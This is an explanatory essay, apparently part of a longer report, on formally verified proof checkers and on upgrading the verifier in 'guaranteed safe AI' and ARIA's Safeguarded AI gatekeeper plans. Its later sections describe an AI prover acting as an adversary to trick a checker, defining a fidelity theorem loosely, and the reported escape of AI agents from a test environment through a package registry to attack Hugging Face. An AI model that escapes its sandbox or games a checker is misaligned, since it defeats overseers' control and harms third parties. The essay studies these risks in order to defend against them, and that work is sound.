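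This proof can catch errors that are easy to miss. Suppose a developer proposes an entry that replaces `x + 1 > x` with "true". The entry is correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for 8-bit signed numbers, which run from −128 to 127, because adding 1 to 127 gives −128. The proof would fail at x = 127, and the developer would have to add a condition or drop the entry.

Keel doesn't need a reflection principle for this, because the proof about an entry concerns the values of the two sides, not whether an older checker could prove them equal, and Lean can define those values directly. Matching BCF's checker exactly would also have been undesirable, because that checker had bugs. Cai and colleagues instead compared the two checkers by testing. On 1,891 separate proofs, Keel accepted every proof that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that BCF's checker had rejected. Keel also rejected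 the forged proofs. Inside Linux, it was 1.3 times as fast overall.

The program that runs in Linux is about 6,600 lines of C, and machine-checked proofs connect it to the Lean version. The proofs also show that it makes no memory errors and that its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size, so an attacker can't stall the machine with a small, awkward proof. Users still have to trust the C compiler, the tool that prints the C code, the formal descriptions of C and of Linux's functions, and the analysis that produces the statements to be proved. Since the proofs are in Lean, they also depend on Lean's kernel.

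The table can only hold rules that fit its pattern language. Seven of Keel's other rules perform calculations, such as putting a sum into a standard form, and each needed its own code and correctness proof. To add another rule of that kind, a developer has to extend both the checker and its soundness proof.

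## Upgrading the verifier in guaranteed-safe AI

Keel determines whether a small program may run inside Linux. Some AI safety researchers want a similar checker for AI systems, so that nothing an AI produces takes effect until a verifier has confirmed it is safe. Like other software, the verifier would need fixes and improvements, and a bad change could let unsafe actions through.

### World model, specification and verifier

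In 2024, 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named this approach guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), they argue that testing can't justify relying on a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the dangerous cases. They point out that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

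Their alternative has three components besides the AI system itself. Suppose the AI controls the water level in a tank.

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. For the tank, it might predict that under the AI's control the level rises by 1 cm each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 cm with probability 2/3. The tank overflows at 10 cm, and the AI's task ends at 0 cm.
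- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Here it might allow a chance of at most 0.5% that the tank ever overflows, starting from 1 cm.
- The verifier provides a proof, or some other guarantee in numbers, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. People are too complicated to predict in detail, so the model can list a range of actions they might take, without probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever of these actions they take.

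Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier, and the verifier has the longest scale. World models range from level 0, where the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications range from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, where the specification is a complete account of everything people might want.

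| Verifier level | Method |
|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee in numbers |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard templates with random variations |
| 4–5 | Automated search for failures, at level 5 with a view of the AI's internal state |
| 6–7 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | Sampling with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | An upper bound on the chance of failure that is certain to hold in the world model, including a proof that the chance is zero |
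| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

A level 9 guarantee for the tank can be quite short. Give each water level a danger score of 2 to the power of the level, divided by 1,024. An AI can search for such a score, and the verifier only has to check three facts:

1. The score is never negative, and it reaches 1 when the tank overflows.
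2. On average, the score does not rise from one minute to the next. At 3 cm, for example, it is 8/1,024. A minute later it is 16/1,024 with probability 1/3 or 4/1,024 with probability 2/3, which averages 8/1,024. The same calculation works at every level from 1 to 9 cm.
3. At the start, the score is 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

Since the average never rises, it stays at or below 0.2%. An overflow would contribute a score of 1, so its probability can't exceed 0.2%, which is within the permitted 0.5%. The exact risk in this model is about 0.1%, so the bound slightly overestimates it.

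### Provably safe systems

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a more sweeping case a year earlier. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general abilities like a human's). In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about the paper, Tegmark (2023) argued that ordinary safeguards try to prevent harm, but trying isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary or a person using a superintelligence. He wants harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics.

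That standard extends to the hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their chips. In the plan Dalrymple and colleagues describe, engineers would therefore start with simple sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering, then combine them into larger systems. For example, a chip might erase its secret keys if someone opened it.

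In a passage that the blogger Stephen Downes quotes, Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with "easier and very well-specified challenges" rather than with a definition of harm to humanity. These early targets include provable cybersecurity, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

AI systems would do most of the proving. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He also reported that checking a proof takes just 300 lines of Python. That figure doesn't apply to Dafny, which had the highest success rate, because Dafny normally relies on Z3, a large automated solver, and no small program re-checks Z3's answers. Lean has a separate kernel but had the lowest success rate, although the tasks differed between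 languages.

### What became of ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to turn the approach into a working system. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within an agreed specification. The most capable AI models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. ARIA hoped to demonstrate this on a task such as balancing an electricity grid, to help persuade the world to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

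ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for specialised machine learning. Dalrymple's reason, quoted in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that he now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In the new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical infrastructure. The programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this to rapid progress, which had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

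Dalrymple, who has moved from director to technical adviser, was gloomier in January. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports his view that the science to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time, so the next best option is to limit the damage.

The programme now builds tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and applies them mainly to cybersecurity. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page includes an autumn call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. This approach has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where components such as the verified operating-system kernel seL4 withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

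ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. It will probably show how well verified software resists attack, but not how a full gatekeeper handles upgrades.

### How these researchers would trust the checker

Dalrymple and colleagues rely mainly on a small checker. They say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so people have to understand that code but not the AI system or the proof. They cite Metamath, the older system on which Carneiro modelled Metamath Zero.

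The figure is realistic for a program that follows fully written-out steps, but it leaves out the definitions. In Appel and colleagues' checker, the axioms and definitions took up more than twice as many lines as the program. A world model of an electricity grid would be much longer, and someone would have to read it.

In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple asked for a proof checker that is itself formally verified. Ammann also wants the checker to stay small and trusted while AI systems do the hard searching. She describes every stored theorem as true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". She expects that, as proofs grow, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they have to audit.

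Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system only for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. ARIA has funded work on "version control" for world models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple also told ARIA that AI systems should be able to extend the toolkit themselves, so it is important to decide who approves the extensions.

But neither the main text of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* nor Ammann's thesis contains a procedure for replacing the verifier. The rules in the next two sections are inferred from how proof assistants change their kernels.

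### Five kinds of upgrade

"Upgrading the verifier" can mean several different changes, and they need different evidence.

| Upgrade | What can justify it | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Faster checker for the same logic | A fidelity theorem | Whether the old checker deserved trust, and whether the running program is the one in the theorem |
| New proof rule | A fidelity theorem, if the old rules could reach the same results | Whether the rule's conditions match the systems it will judge |
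| Stronger logic | A soundness proof from a new assumption | Whether to believe the assumption |
| New way of bounding probabilities | An ordinary theorem in the existing logic, if the method has a proof | Whether its assumptions hold, and how much statistical doubt is acceptable |
| New world model or specification | A proof that the old guarantee covers the new case, or else a new safety proof | Whether the model fits the world and the specification says what people want |

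Ammann wants checkers that work in parallel, so that AI agents don't have to wait for one slow kernel. But parallel checking creates a new risk of accepting circular proofs. Suppose the proof of lemma 1 uses lemma 2, and the proof of lemma 2 uses lemma 1. If two processors check them at the same time and each assumes the other lemma, they accept both, even if both are false. A fidelity theorem for the new checker would have to show that this can't happen.

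Re-checking every proof with the old checker before each action would cancel the gain in speed, but the old checker could still audit the proofs afterwards. The new checker would approve an action at once, and the old one would re-check the proof later, perhaps after an hour. This is reasonable only for reversible actions.

If the upgrade fixes a soundness bug, agreement with the old checker is no assurance that the new one is sound. Mathematicians can re-check a library while everyone waits, but a certified AI system may be running an electricity grid when the bug is found. Operators then have to choose between leaving the system in control and switching to a backup. Short approval periods help because certificates from the faulty checker soon expire.

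**A new proof rule.** The proof about the tank checks the average score at nine water levels. Suppose the level rises with probability p, and the score multiplies by c for each centimetre. A new rule could replace the nine calculations with one:

```
p × c + (1 − p) / c  ≤  1
```

With p = 1/3 and c = 2, the left side is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so the rule accepts the score. Multiplying both sides by the current score gives the old calculation at any level, which is the core of a fidelity theorem. The rule assumes that the level changes by exactly 1 cm a minute. If rain can raise it by 2 cm in a minute, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the tank, and a person has to notice this.

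Shorter proofs can also cause trouble between organisations. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will let countries or companies that don't trust one another verify each other's AI systems, but a party that keeps the old checker can't read proofs that use the new rule. Even if a fidelity theorem shows that a longer proof exists without that rule, the party may reasonably want to see one, so a shared system should be able to write proofs out in the old format.

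**A stronger logic.** Nothing about the tank requires new axioms, but they might become useful for proving general theorems about verifiers, as in Fallenstein and Kumar's work. How much someone has to believe about a new axiom depends on the kind of safety claim.

Kang and Kim explain that if a theory proves that a violation never happens in a model, the theory's consistency is enough to make the claim true. If some run of the model did contain a violation, the theory could also prove that by following the run step by step, and so would be inconsistent. Consistency isn't enough for a claim such as "the backup eventually closes the valve", because a consistent theory can prove that a program will stop when it never does. Engineers can avoid this problem by specifying a deadline, since following the run up to the deadline settles whether the valve closes in time.

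Suppose a new method multiplies the failure rates of two water sensors to bound the chance that both fail at once. Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar calculation for self-driving cars and state that it requires the failures to be independent. The existing checker can verify the multiplication rule, which is an ordinary theorem, but it cannot verify that two sensors in the same dirty water fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt such assumptions.

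Replacing a proof with sampling weakens the guarantee, even if both methods give the same number. A long series of simulated runs without a failure makes a high failure rate unlikely, provided the runs are a fair sample, but some doubt always remains. A level 9 proof leaves no such statistical doubt, so no fidelity theorem can turn a sampling result into a level 9 bound.

**A changed world model or specification.** Suppose new measurements show that the tank's level rises with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3. The exact risk of overflow goes from 0.1% to about 0.9%, above the permitted 0.5%. The old proof was correct, but it used an inaccurate model of the tank. The verifier's software doesn't need to change, but the AI system needs a new safety proof, which in this case doesn't exist.

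An old proof remains valid if the old model already allowed everything the new one does, and the checker can verify a proof that it did. If the old model had allowed any probability up to 0.4, lowering the maximum to 1/3 would leave every earlier guarantee valid. An old proof also holds if people relax the limit on overflows from 0.5% to 1%. If they tighten it to 0.15%, the bound of 0.2% is no longer good enough, and the AI has to find a score that gives a tighter bound.

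### Whether a fixed checker escapes the tiling problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a harder form of upgrade in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of successors much like itself, which in turn approve similar successors. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that reasons in a theory T from proving that whatever its successor proves safe in T is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but considered them only a partial solution.

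A fixed checker avoids the obstacle as long as every action comes with its own proof. When a more capable AI replaces the old one, the checker works whether or not the new AI reasons well, because it checks each proof individually, as it did for the old AI. However, the new AI can take only actions whose proofs the old checker accepts.

The checker can also change without bringing the obstacle back if each new version has a fidelity theorem about the original rules, as in Milawa. People outside the system decide once to trust those rules, so the system never has to prove them sound.

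The checker's size affects how many bugs it is likely to have, but a fixed checker avoids this obstacle whether it has 300 lines or 20,000.

The same problem arises when a safety proof depends on future approvals. Suppose the AI asks to start a week-long repair that leaves the tank without its overflow pipe. It argues that this is safe because the checker will allow only safe actions during the week. To accept this argument, the checker would need a proof that whatever it later approves is safe, which is again the reflection principle.

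Engineers can get around this by putting a much simpler test in charge during the repair. Suppose an open valve raises the level by at most 1 cm a minute, and closing it stops the rise at once. Each minute, the test lets the AI do as it likes if the level is 8 cm or lower, and otherwise closes the valve. The checker can then prove that the level never passes 9 cm:

1. The level starts at 8 cm or lower.
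2. From 8 cm or lower it can rise to at most 9 cm in the next minute. Above 8 cm the valve is closed, so it doesn't rise.
3. The tank overflows only at 10 cm.

The proof does not depend on any assumption about the AI. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about everything T proves, but this test only compares a water level with the number 8. Dalrymple and colleagues call for run-time monitors and trustworthy backup controllers. The tiling problem is another reason to have them.

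The problem also returns if someone exempts a successor from checking. If the successor is an ordinary neural network that controls a valve, the verifier can analyse how the network responds to each possible input. But if the successor makes decisions by proving theorems that nobody will check, the case for its safety depends on those theorems being true, which can't be proved in T in general. It could be proved in a stronger logic, as Fallenstein and Kumar showed, if people accept that logic's extra assumptions in advance. An AI system that could adopt new axioms whenever it needed them would avoid the obstacle, but its safety would no longer be guaranteed.

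### Errors in the model and the specification

The most common objection is that the checker is not the main danger. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, not the world, and that the most serious AI threats involve systems too complex to model and measure precisely. The tank is a mild example, since an error of less than 0.07 in one probability was enough to break the specification, and even a perfect checker would not have detected it.

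Some supporters of formal methods share the worry. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* distinguishes the gap between a specification and the world from the problem of getting people to state what they want. The gap lets secrets leak through a channel the specification doesn't mention, such as a computer's power use. The newsletter dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from its name at the end of 2025, partly because the word "guarantee" doesn't suggest several imperfect layers of defence.

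Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells. They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, any safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI that can carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible.

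The last reply is the weakest because the AI's predictions may exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit, and causing harm may require far less accuracy than ruling it out.

The first reply is sound, but it can greatly weaken guarantees. In their own simple example, a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step supports a guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. Suppose the tank's model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong each minute. Even a proof that the tank never overflows would then justify only about 87% confidence over a day and 36% over a week. This decline is a strong argument for short approval periods.

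The objection also affects how much to spend on the verifier. If there is a 5% chance of a serious error in the model and a 0.1% chance of one in the checker, perfecting the checker hardly reduces the total risk. A better checker matters more for software security, because engineers can describe a program much more exactly than a human body. ARIA's current work is in this area, where Dickson's criticism is weakest.

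### When the prover is an adversary

An estimate such as 0.1% assumes that errors happen by accident, but Tegmark and Omohundro assume an opponent that looks for errors. The AI system writing the proofs could be that opponent.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the prover only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It would then know little about the outside world and have no direct way to act on it. But this training would still teach it the subjects needed to attack a proof checker. The models that found proofs of `False` in 2026 did so by reading code and writing proofs.

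In 2025 Dalrymple also told ARIA that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true if the kernel is correct, but the Collatz case showed that a single file could defeat two kernels at once. A gatekeeper would therefore need several checkers, preferably including one proved correct down to its machine code.

Upgrades warrant more caution than ordinary approvals because a false fidelity theorem installs a checker that may let through any number of bad actions or controllers, while a false safety proof lets through only one. Since upgrades are rare, operators can run every available checker on the theorem, wait several weeks and invite attacks.

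They should also write the theorem's statement themselves. An AI that wrote it could define "provable by the old rules" so loosely that the theorem was true but meant nothing. Comparator's trusted file guards against a similar trick in Lean.

### Routes around the checker

A proof also protects only against actions that pass through the checker. Kang and Kim illustrate this with the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026. The environment was isolated except for a connection to a package registry, a server from which programs download software, and the registry had limited internet access. The agents got out through the registry, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

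A sandbox like this one monitors the program inside and blocks forbidden steps, but it doesn't establish that the program is safe. It works only if every way out passes through it. If engineers can list all the ways out, they can check them one by one. Otherwise they need a proof that covers every way out.

Even that proof would describe only a model of the system. In the model behind OpenAI's tests, the registry only fetched packages, but the real one could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof for the model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. They therefore recommend designing such systems from the start so that they can be proved safe, instead of attempting a proof afterwards.

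Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs down to the hardware, which would close many hidden routes, but someone would still have to compare the finished machine with its specification.

A gatekeeper that receives new versions needs a channel for delivering them, much like the package registry, and attackers can target that channel. If it can overwrite the checker without a valid fidelity theorem, an attacker doesn't need a false proof. The program that installs updates therefore belongs in the trusted base, along with the keys that authorise them and the people who hold those keys.
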